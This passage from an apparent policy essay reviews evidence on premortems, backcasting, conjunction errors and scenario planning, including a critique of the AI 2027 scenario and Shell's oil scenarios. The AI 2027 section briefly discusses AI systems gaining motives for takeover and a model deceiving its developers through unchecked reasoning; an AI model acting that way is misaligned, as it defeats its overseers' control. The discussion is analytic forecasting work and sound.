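A planner could also ask an AI model to imagine the failure. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried a premortem instruction as one of 37 additions to a plain request for a forecast. They put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).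 Lower scores are better.

The premortem improved the score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. The premortem did not make the models more cautious either. Their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points from 50% with the premortem and 13.4 points with the plain request. These models are now far out of date, and the test measured forecasts rather than the weaknesses a model could find in a plan.

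Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, looked more directly at hidden assumptions. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 news events several times each. They define a crux as a question on which a model's separate attempts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. A crux is similar to a load-bearing assumption. Before comparing the attempts, the researchers asked a model to predict the cruxes.

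The predictions matched the actual cruxes less often than a random shuffle of the same questions would have. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but its forecasts actually differed on questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Predicting where forecasts will disagree is a different task from explaining a failure, so this poor result is only indirect evidence about premortems.

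Reading a single finished forecast worked better than asking in advance but still missed many cruxes. In the basketball forecasts, comparing five of the nine attempts revealed 61 percent of the distinct cruxes found by comparing all nine, and comparing seven revealed 83 percent. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require many attempts. A developer should therefore ask an AI model for a premortem several times, in separate conversations, and look for where the answers disagree.

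## Does working backward from a desired future improve plans?

Planning backward makes people more realistic about when they will finish a task. In small experiments with students, it also raised motivation and exam results. There is much less evidence that it improves a strategy lasting decades, and the best of it comes from three Dutch projects with no comparison group.

### Robinson's procedure

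In *Futures under glass* (1990), published eight years after *Energy backcasting*, Robinson extended the method to national environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. Analysts state their goals and any constraints, such as a limit on cost. They describe a future that satisfies both, trace a path from it back to the present, and check whether the path is feasible and what side effects it would have. If the path fails, they can change it or the goal and try again.

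Suppose a country wants no home to burn gas for heating by 2050, and has promised that nobody will have to scrap a working boiler. In 2050, all 15 million homes would use heat pumps or a neighbourhood heating network. A gas boiler lasts about 15 years, so shops must sell the last one by 2035. From then on, about a million boilers will wear out each year, and installers will have to replace each one with a heat pump or a network connection. The installers need training before 2035, so colleges have to expand their courses around 2030.

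An analyst extending the trend would start from current sales. If installers fit 100,000 heat pumps in 2026 and the number grows by 20,000 a year, they will fit 280,000 in 2035. An electricity company can use that figure to decide how much power to supply, but it doesn't show that the government's goal requires more than three times as many installations. Mander and colleagues (2008), who reviewed British energy scenarios, note that forward-looking scenarios extend a few key drivers, whereas addressing a problem like climate change requires society to move away from its long-term trends. A planner working backward can still use the trend to measure how far the plan must depart from it.

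Testing the path might show that the electricity grid can't supply enough power to heat every home on the coldest evening of the year. The analysts could then add better insulation to the end state. They could also keep some gas boilers as backup, but that would change the goal.

Tracing the path is the step with the least guidance. *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting*, an article in the Journal of Futures Studies, finds few specifics in the literature on how to do it. It quotes the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg, who wrote in 1996 that backcasting was better seen as a general approach than as a method.

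Dreborg was more definite about when to use backcasting. According to Quist's (2007) summary in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, he thought it suited complex, persistent problems that need major change, especially when dominant trends are part of the problem and markets cannot satisfactorily solve it. The time horizon also has to be long enough for slow-developing alternatives. Gas heating meets all these conditions. The law on testing AI models meets most of them, since companies don't bear all the harm their models could cause, but a fast takeoff might not leave enough time to develop an alternative.

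### Do backward planners make better predictions?

Backward planning had many advocates but no experimental tests, according to *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016). The paper reports four experiments in which some people planned a task from the last step to the first, others planned from first to last, and a third group was not told which order to use. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

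| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imaginary date | 232 students | 31 minutes early | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imaginary 12-page paper | 136 students | 2.3 days early | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own | 147 students | 2.8 days early | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project of their own | 187 online workers | 2.6 days early | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

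Backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline in every experiment. The pooled difference was 0.39 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. They did not expect to spend more hours on the work itself, so they were probably allowing for interruptions and delays. Starting from the deadline may also have pulled their predictions towards it. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people wrote out a full plan before predicting when they would finish.

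Among the 125 people in the last experiment who later reported finishing their projects, backward planners finished an average of 0.18 days later than they had predicted, compared with 1.93 days for forward planners and 1.21 days for people given no instructions. Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to more cautious predictions, since planning direction had no significant effect on when people finished.

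The averages suggest that caution is only about half the explanation. Among those who finished, backward planners predicted they would finish about two-thirds of a day later than everyone else predicted, but they actually finished about three-quarters of a day earlier than the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Backward planning may therefore improve foresight, performance or both.

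A strategist would care more about whether backward planners noticed more obstacles. They did in both experiments with imaginary tasks, but not in either experiment with real projects. The pooled effect on obstacles, 0.33 standard deviations, is probably too high, because the published table appears to repeat the first experiment's results in the column for the fourth. This apparent error barely affects the result for predicted finishing times.

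### Motivation and exam results

Jooyoung Park, Fang-Chi Lu and William Hedgcock tested whether backward planning also helps people reach their goals. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (2017), they report that it increased students' motivation, made them more confident of success and improved their performance. They ran five studies with about 300 university students, according to Peking University HSBC Business School's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* (2018).

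In one study, 44 undergraduates planned for an exam using the same 15 activities, such as reading a chapter or reviewing key concepts. Half planned forward from the present and half backward from the exam. In another study, backward planners completed more of a seven-day study plan. In a third, they did significantly better than forward planners on a real exam, although both groups had wanted similar grades.

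The benefits appeared only for complex goals, such as preparing for a comprehensive final exam, and they don't seem to have come from better plans. The two groups' plans looked very similar, and Hedgcock concluded that the effects came from how the students had made the plans. If a government would reach the same strategy by planning forward or backward, planning backward would help only if officials then carried out the strategy with more energy.

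These effects may also be smaller than they look. In *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, a master's thesis that extends the work, Ünlü (2024) reports that Park's team chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.90 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.39 effect on predicted finishing times in the other team's experiments. With 22 students in each group, a study would detect an effect of 0.39 only about a quarter of the time, and the studies that did detect it would tend to overestimate it.

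The two teams also explain their results in nearly opposite ways. Wiese and colleagues thought that planning backward disrupts an idealised story of success and draws attention to obstacles. *Trying to Get Ahead?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of Park's research, suggests that starting from the goal leads people to assume success, whereas planning forward makes them think through obstacles. Both results could be right, since someone can expect to finish later and still be more confident of finishing. But if Park's team has the better explanation, a backcast could make planners more confident without revealing what might stop them.

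Evidence on more distant goals is mixed. Ünlü asked 104 people to organise an imaginary event with 19 tasks, either one month or six months away. Backward planning made people feel more optimistic and less pressed for time, particularly when the event was six months away. But it didn't make their plans clearer, and they found it harder than forward planning (4.8 out of 7 for difficulty, compared with 3.4). *Started from the future now we're here* (Boulton, 2019) asked students to plan towards an ideal future self. Across three studies, there was some evidence that backward planning increased motivation for short-term visions, but not for long-term ones.

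### From personal tasks to strategy

The experiments on finishing times tested only people planning alone, but a national strategy nearly always comes from a group. A student preparing for an exam also knows roughly what revision involves and can do it alone, while a government planning to end gas heating needs manufacturers, installers, households and future parliaments to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. The government's plan may also depend on technology that nobody has built yet.

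An older experiment is closer to strategic work. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, recruited 64 professional planners with an average of 20 years' business experience. Each planner worked on two simulated company cases, one with scenarios set in the future and one with scenarios presented as if they had already happened.

The planners wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward. The extra statements were ideas for action, since the number on what to monitor was about the same (2.5 and 2.6). Two expert judges found no significant difference on any of 18 questions about the quality of the plans.

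Some planners may benefit more than others. Rollier and Turner found that the half of participants who used the past tense most received higher ratings when looking back. But the researchers formed this group after seeing what people wrote, and its members had also scored higher when looking forward. They may have been better planners who were willing to follow the exercise.

### Three Dutch backcasts, up to ten years later

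Quist followed up three Dutch backcasts seven to ten years after they ended. They covered meat alternatives, household food, and multipurpose rural land. The meat project began from a vision of 2040 in which new protein foods had replaced 40 percent of meat. According to lecture slides from TU Delft (2007), it involved 30 researchers and nine institutes, with funding from the Dutch government and companies.

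*Backcasting for a sustainable future* reports that a backcasting exercise "may, but does not automatically" lead to substantial further activity. Where activity continued, it was in niches within research, business, government and public life. Networks of people had found enough money and other resources to keep working, and they still took direction from the original visions even as members came and went. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011) returned to the subject in a journal article subtitled "from vision to niche".

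Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this activity the backcasts caused. A company that joined a project on meat alternatives was probably interested in them already, and might have developed new products anyway. A fairer test would compare these projects with others that had similar funding and participants but planned forward from the present. Quist had also worked on sustainable meat alternatives in 1994 and later ran the household food backcast himself. This gave him detailed knowledge of the cases, but perhaps also a reason to look for lasting effects.

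Continued activity is also a poor measure of whether a plan was sound, because a plan with an impossible step can still attract research funding for ten years.

### Who chooses the ending?

Critics of backcasting can object that its most contentious decision, which future to pursue, comes before the analysis starts. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) describes a workshop in which participants work backward from a desired future already outlined. By the time they discuss how to reach that future, it may be too late to dispute whether they should pursue it.

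The backcast for the testing law has this problem because it starts with evaluators catching dangerous models in 2032. Some people think companies shouldn't build such models at all, and others think the state shouldn't inspect them. Both groups reject the ending, but a list of budgets and hiring dates has no place for their objections.

Participation helps only if people can change the desired future. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* reports that a workshop the agency co-sponsored found great differences in how much prominence backcasting approaches give to participation. In *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy propose adding a decision method based on people's values to the final step of a backcast. That would work best if analysts had traced paths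 to several rival futures, so that people could compare what each one required.

Imagining an outcome in detail can also change people's minds about it. Rollier and Turner describe a 1984 exercise in which managers at a film-lending library read invented accounts as if five years had passed. Looking forward, one manager would have supported funding an activity, but after looking back on it, the manager said, "I didn't like what happened."

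Choosing the ending first can also hide impossible steps. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* explains that a search starting from the goal considers only actions linked to that goal, but may include situations that nobody can reach from the present. A backcast can have the same flaw if each step would lead to the next but the first is impossible.

Defenders can reply that a backcast makes such steps visible, because writing one requires stating what must happen before the goal is reached. This is a good reply when the steps are specific. "Trained staff by 2029" sounds routine, but "300 people able to test the most powerful models, hired on government salaries by 2029" shows why the plan might fail. Physical steps are easier to check than political ones. Engineers can calculate whether a grid could heat 15 million homes, but not whether a legislature will pass a law.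 This difference matters for recommendations that depend on governments acting, such as *AI 2040*.

Planners can look for impossible steps in a backcast by also working forward from the present and seeing whether the two paths meet. The backcast of the testing law requires a budget by 2028 and trained evaluators by 2029. But if hiring takes a year and training takes two, the first evaluators hired with a budget approved in 2028 would finish training in 2031. The government would have to fund the work two years earlier, borrow evaluators from elsewhere or accept a later date.

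## Do detailed stories distort judgments of probability?

A plan can consist entirely of feasible steps and still be unlikely to succeed, because every step has to happen. People often overlook this when the steps form a story. Adding a plausible cause to a predicted event can make the prediction seem more likely, even though the event and that cause together are less likely than the event alone. Imagining or explaining an outcome also tends to make people expect it. Writing several stories sometimes corrects these errors, but it can also make every outcome seem too likely.

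### The conjunction rule

According to the conjunction rule, two events together cannot be more probable than either alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). The chance that a court weakens the testing law and companies then stop cooperating cannot be higher than the chance that companies stop cooperating, because they could also stop for other reasons.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Then they asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer cannot be more likely than the first, but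 85 percent of the students chose it.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked another group how likely it was that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. Even then, 57 percent rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Expertise did not prevent the error either. Across five medical problems, an average of 91 percent of doctors ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

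Linda's story misleads people because she sounds like a feminist. Imagined histories also supply causes and motives, which can mislead people too. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen at random, 58 percent of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 percent when the age belonged to a different man and so no longer helped explain the heart attack. In another test, students thought a suspect was more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed an employee at all.

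Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts, questioning 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times higher. The table also includes a question about a flood, which 245 students answered, and one about oil.

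| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

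Each forecaster saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online article about these experiments, points out that the first group therefore can't have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. But the design doesn't show which group was wrong. The invasion may have made the second group's estimate too high, or the first group may have guessed too low because it overlooked an obvious way for relations to collapse, in which case the story helped the second group.

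Tversky and Kahneman accept that people may underestimate plain events as well as overestimate vivid ones. They also chose questions that would produce the error, so their results don't show how often people make it in ordinary planning.

### Likely steps and unlikely stories

Suppose a future history has 20 steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. If each step has an 80 percent chance, the total falls to about 1 percent. This arithmetic explains the "illusion of certainty" that Sun described.

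An outcome can be much more likely than any one story about it. Suppose ten mutually exclusive stories end in the same outcome, and each has a 3 percent chance of coming true. The outcome then has at least a 30 percent chance, even though a critic could correctly call each story improbable.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probabilities by imagining scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. For example, suppose the testing law has to pass, survive a court challenge, receive a budget, attract evaluators, keep them independent and win the companies' cooperation. Even if each step has a 90 percent chance given the ones before, the law has only a 53 percent chance of success.

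The law has a 47 percent chance of failing, but that chance is spread over six stories. The law has a 10 percent chance of failing at the first step, 9 percent at the second, and so on down to about 6 percent at the last. Success is more than five times as likely as any single failure story, so an official who compares the stories one by one will be far too confident of success. A premortem can help because it collects many ways to fail at once.

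### Imagining an outcome

People often judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can think of a way for it to happen. Kahneman and Tversky called this the simulation heuristic. It is a reasonable shortcut, since an outcome that can happen in many ways is usually easier to imagine. But how easily someone can imagine an outcome also depends on what they have read and on what makes a good plot, so Shlegeris's difficulty in writing a consistent story about a slow takeoff is only weak evidence against a slow takeoff.

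Just imagining an event can change how likely people think it is. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carter won, but the students who had imagined his victory had no better evidence for it than the others.

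Explaining an event has a similar effect. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an earlier experiment in which people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explained why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely. In another study, people who had explained a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

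Hirt and Markman also summarise a 1991 review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, who traced the effect to how people approach the task. To explain an outcome, they temporarily assume it is true. They then look for evidence that fits, interpret unclear evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. When they later judge how likely the outcome is, they don't fully undo the assumption.

Prospective hindsight asks people to make this assumption. Premortems may lower confidence by revealing real faults in the plan, but Koehler's account suggests that participants may also expect failure simply because they have spent half an hour treating it as a fact. Researchers could separate these effects by running premortems on both sound and flawed plans. If participants are learning about the plan, their confidence should fall further when it is flawed.

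By this account, imagining success should raise confidence, but Keysor and colleagues found no clear effect when students imagined that their university's plan had succeeded and explained why. Perhaps most students already expected it to succeed, so the exercise gave them little new to imagine.

### Why lists raise estimates

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

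P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose the support an official finds for "the testing law fails" is 3 and for "the law succeeds" is 7. The official will give failure a 30 percent chance. A colleague replaces "fails" with "fails because of a court ruling, a shortage of evaluators, a foreign competitor or something else". If the longer description brings more evidence to mind and raises the support for failure to 7, the official's estimate rises to 50 percent, although nothing about the law has changed. Listing several ways for the law to succeed would bring the estimate back down.

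Brenner and Koehler call the short description an implicit disjunction and the list an explicit one. Replacing the description with the list is "unpacking". This usually increases support because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or had not taken seriously, though a list of far-fetched examples can reduce it.

Support theory also predicts when probability estimates will total 100 percent. They do when there are only two outcomes, because people compare the same two descriptions whichever one they are judging. With three or more, people compare each outcome with a vague "anything else", which receives too little support, so the total exceeds 100 percent. Suppose the law could survive, lose in court or be repealed, and each outcome has a support of 4. When someone judges one outcome, the other two should have a combined support of 8, but lumped together as "anything else"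 they may get only 5. Each outcome then receives a probability of 4/9, or 44 percent, and the total is 133 percent.

This effect can be useful. If officials have underestimated the chance of failure because they haven't thought about the courts, a list that mentions the courts makes their estimate more accurate. If they have already allowed for the courts, the same list will make their estimate too pessimistic.

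### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios help professional political forecasters. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project lasting almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes the basic method. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election.

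Tetlock's main finding was that "foxes", who are open-minded, predicted better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. He then had experts imagine many different futures for Canada and the Japanese economy. Consultants recommend such exercises to cure overconfidence, and foxes might seem most likely to benefit.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), reports that the opposite happened. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to roughly 100 percent. Afterwards, the average expert's total was 158 percent. The experts had considered increasingly specific paths, including one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. They found each path plausible enough to give it some probability, but didn't lower the probabilities of the others by the same amount.

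The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Foxes who specialised in the subject were affected most, because they knew enough to invent convincing paths and were willing to take them seriously. Hedgehogs were less affected because they dismissed possibilities that didn't fit their theory.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the total of 158 percent, which would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada. Tetlock could compare the forecasts with only one actual history of each country, and Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995. If they had voted for it, some of the higher estimates might have looked accurate.

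Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would make the estimates add up to 100 percent and turn an estimate of 30 percent into 19 percent. But if the experts had imagined ten ways for Canada to break up and only one for it to stay together, breakup would still get too high a probability.

The result is a warning for AI strategy because the people who write its future histories tend to be specialists who take unusual possibilities seriously and resemble Tetlock's foxes more than his hedgehogs.

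### Is AI 2027 one improbable path?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI 2027 persuades through storytelling rather than forecasting, and compares its appeal to the Linda problem. In his view, the darker of its two endings depends on a series of unlikely developments: AI agents become reliable, developers invent new ways for models to think and remember, politicians make particular choices, and the AI systems develop motives for taking over.

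Marcus imagines eight such conditions, each independent and with a 5 percent chance of holding. The chance that all eight hold is about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that the story's ending, in which domesticated human-like creatures have replaced people, has a chance "indistinguishable from zero" of happening within a decade.

Marcus is right that the exact story is very unlikely, and Kokotajlo agrees. But Marcus's estimate is so low mostly because he treats the conditions as independent, for simplicity. In AI 2027, an AI system that is good at research helps to build a better one, so early successes make later ones more likely. Suppose the first condition has a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole series then has a chance of about 1 in 2,560, ten million times higher than Marcus's estimate. These figures are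 as invented as his, but they show that a critic who multiplies probabilities has to estimate how each step affects the next.

The calculation also treats all eight conditions as necessary. They may be necessary for the story as written, but people could lose control of AI in other ways. In AI 2027, for instance, a model reasons in a form that people can't read, but a model that reasoned in plain English could still deceive its developers if nobody checked what it wrote. The chance of losing control is the sum of the chances of all the separate paths to it.

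Defenders of AI 2027 can therefore reply that it illustrates a likely class of outcomes. The reply is sound in principle, but the story can't show that the class is likely, so someone has to estimate that probability separately. If ten mutually exclusive stories lead to the same outcome, together they give it a 30 percent chance if each story has a 3 percent chance, but only a 0.1 percent chance if each has a 0.01 percent chance.

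Defenders also have to say what belongs to the class. "AI causes serious problems" is likely to come true but is of little use to a government. "A misaligned system seizes power by 2030 after automating AI research" would be much more useful to know, but is less likely. Tversky and Kahneman describe a general trade-off in forecasting, in which more informative predictions are more likely to be wrong. An author who wants credit for a specific story shouldn't switch to defending the vague class when someone challenges the story's probability.

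Marcus complains that the scenario gives no probabilities for its crucial steps, but he acknowledges that an appendix contains forecasts of when AI will become superhuman at coding. Of the three forecasters (one of them a team), only one gave at least a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2027, and all three thought it could take much longer. The forecasts therefore gave readers a reason to doubt the story's dates but did not rule out a similar outcome later.

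Marcus partly conflates these two questions. He says that if one step arrives late, the rest of the timeline moves back, but also that the whole scenario fails if any step doesn't happen. If events ran three years late, AI 2027 would be a poor forecast of dates, but its ending could still happen. Events since 2025 are better evidence about the dates than any multiplication of probabilities.

### When several stories help

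Kokotajlo himself argued that people should write more scenarios to counter the illusion of certainty. Hirt and Markman's three experiments support this. Participants who explained two hypothetical outcomes gave less biased estimates than those who explained one, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. Someone who had explained how the testing law succeeded could then explain how it was repealed, or how it stayed in force but made little difference.

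Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second outcome led people to think of further possibilities on their own. They rejected two other explanations, that people were splitting the difference between the two outcomes or that they were choosing the middle of the scale because they were confused. How plausible people found the second outcome also mattered, so adding an implausibly happy ending to a frightening story may do little good.

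AI 2027 has two endings, which share the same history until a decision to slow down or keep racing. Comparing them may help readers judge what would follow from that decision. It can't correct their judgment of how likely the rapid progress before it is, because both versions include that progress. For that, readers would need a story in which progress was slower.

A second story may not fully remove the bias created by the first. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an experiment in which people examined invented data and explained why firefighters who took risks did better or worse at their jobs. Explaining the opposite result as well greatly reduced the bias, but people still leaned towards their first explanation.

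Litchfield and Fan ran two experiments about a fast-food chain whose employees were stealing. People who wrote several explanations became more willing to look for information before acting, but having several good explanations could also make them feel that they didn't need more data. Scenario planners try to avoid favouring one explanation by developing several before judging any of them. Litchfield and Fan found few rigorous studies of whether this works, including the management scholar Paul Schoemaker's 1993 work.

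Two stories reduced bias in Hirt and Markman's experiments, while many stories increased it in Tetlock's. The way people gave their answers may explain the difference. On a single scale running from one outcome to another, moving towards one means moving away from the other. When people rate each outcome separately, a new story can raise one estimate without lowering the others. Several stories are therefore most likely to help when they cover rival outcomes in similar detail and people have to divide a fixed total between them, and most likely to inflate all the estimates when people keep adding specific paths and rate each one separately.

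The Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting project that Tetlock helped to lead, taught some of its forecasters to develop scenarios. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that their training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. Forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, either in scenarios or in probabilistic reasoning. Collins calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a similar approach, in which researchers plan for several futures and put explicit probabilities on possible events.

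Rewording a question can also reduce this error. In one version of the heart-attack question, 65 percent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When Tversky and Kahneman first asked what percentage of men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31 percent. It fell to 25 percent when they asked how many of 100 men fit each description instead of what percentage did, and to 11 percent when they made both changes.

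A reader of a future history could use the same technique by imagining 100 possible futures. If AI agents become good at research by the stated date in 40 of them, and then greatly speed up progress in 20 of those 40, the story can come true in at most 20, however convincing its later chapters are.

These techniques make estimates consistent with one another, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. For example, giving an AI takeover a 5 percent chance and its absence 95 percent obeys the rules of probability, but so does reversing the two numbers. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, a review covering expert judgment, statistical forecasts, prediction markets and scenario planning, concludes that all of them are problematic for rare, high-impact events.

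## What have governments and firms gained from these exercises?

These exercises have given firms and governments some early warnings, and they have changed a few decisions as a result. It is harder to say whether those decisions were better, because almost nobody has compared an organisation that ran such an exercise with a similar one that did not.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Popular accounts say that Shell's planners foresaw the 1973 oil crisis and made the company rich. Mind Tools, a management training site, credits their preparations with raising Shell from seventh to second among oil companies in profitability within a year. The magazine strategy+business adds that scenarios alerted Shell's directors to the oil shock of 1979, the price collapse of 1986 and the fall of the Soviet Union.

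Pierre Wack, who directed the work from 1971 to 1981, was more modest about its early results. In *Scenarios* (1985), he recalls that Shell's first set described four possible futures and gave managers nothing to act on. Shell's expansion plans assumed that oil-producing countries would keep raising their output, so for the next set, in 1972, his team asked whether each country would want to. They found that no major exporter had both ample oil and ample use for the revenue. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend. Iran could spend the money, but within a few years it would be pumping oil faster than new oil was found.

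The planners also wrote a scenario in which oil supply kept up with demand, and called it "three miracles". The first miracle was that explorers found huge reserves in every oil region at once. Shell's staff put the chance at 30 percent for each region, so the chance of success in even three independent regions was below 3 percent. The second was that producing countries pumped as much as their customers wanted and left the money in banks, where inflation would erode it. The third was that there was no war, accident or unusual surge in demand, since the world would have had no spare capacity to cope with one. Writing out the scenario in full exposed the assumptions it depended on, which is also the aim of scenario scrutiny.

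Shell's top managers responded by extending scenario planning to more of the company and informally warning the governments of oil-importing countries. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He thought a revised set in 1973 did better. It warned that the crisis would affect each country differently, and Shell gave its national companies more freedom to respond. That October, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, which, as Wack admits, convinced any managers who still had doubts. The embargo makes it hard to tell how much managers learned from the scenarios themselves.

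The scenarios were right about the direction of events but wrong about the date and the price. Wack's team had expected the break in about 1975. The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, according to *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year after the scenarios, had privately guessed $10 to $12, which proved about right. A manager who treated $6.15 as the worst case would have been badly underprepared.

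The clearest link between a scenario and a decision is an embarrassing investment by Shell. Its 1971 scenarios suggested that expensive oil would encourage coal and nuclear power. Jefferson reports that this led Shell in 1973 to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the share in 1981. The planners had been right about trouble with oil but not about what would replace it. Some of their colleagues had already pointed out that nuclear plants took a long time to build.

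Historians disagree about how much else changed. Thomas Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022), a study of Wack's papers and British government archives, reports that the historian Bretton Fosbrook questioned in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull thinks Wack's papers show that they did. He also thinks the scenarios influenced Edward Heath's government in Britain. Shell wanted that government to promote energy saving, because if customers could manage with less oil, producing countries would have less power over them and the company would face less risk of nationalisation.

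Jenny Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. If she is right, Shell's gains included influence. A government that receives a scenario from a company, including an AI company, should therefore ask what the company wants it to do.

Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages, so Shell's method was not the only way to foresee the crisis. Shell's rise in profits is also weak evidence that the scenarios helped. The 1972 scenarios were only about a year old when the embargo began, and Wack says a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service. New facilities therefore can't explain a jump in profits within a year, though cancelling or delaying projects could have saved money sooner.

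A decision Shell made in 1981 is a better test, because its rivals faced the same choice and decided differently. After the Iran–Iraq war broke out, other oil companies stockpiled oil while Shell sold its excess before prices fell, according to the editors' introduction to Wack's article. But this is a single decision, and the introduction doesn't show that a scenario prompted it.

The method's place at Shell was not secure even after its success in the 1970s. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees, report in *Living in the Futures* (2013) that top managers largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s and that the company nearly ended the practice at least three times. They also report that when planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the planners usually offered two.

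### Do firms that plan this way do better?

Experiments can show more clearly than company histories whether scenarios change people's judgments. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues asked experts to assess long-term investments before and after using scenarios. Using several scenarios did not consistently make the experts less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose if it looked useful in the scenario they had considered and fell if it did not. They also came to prefer more flexible investments.

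Flexibility is sensible when the future is uncertain, but it usually costs extra. A port authority might pay more for land it can later use for either ships or railways, and never need the choice. The experiment can't show whether the experts' new judgments were better, which would take decades to learn, but it suggests that whoever chooses the scenarios can influence which projects look attractive.

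In *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018), Rohrbeck and Kum compared how well companies were preparing for the future in 2008 with how they performed in 2015. The companies whose foresight best matched their needs were 33 percent more profitable than average, and their market value grew far faster.

Foresight was measured seven years before profit, so the later profits cannot have paid for the earlier planning. But a well-run company may be good at both foresight and making money, and a company that was already rich in 2008 could more easily afford a planning department. Foresight in this sense also includes much besides imagined histories, such as tracking new technologies and passing the information to people who can use it. The result is encouraging for companies that watch for change, but it is little evidence on whether they should write imagined histories.

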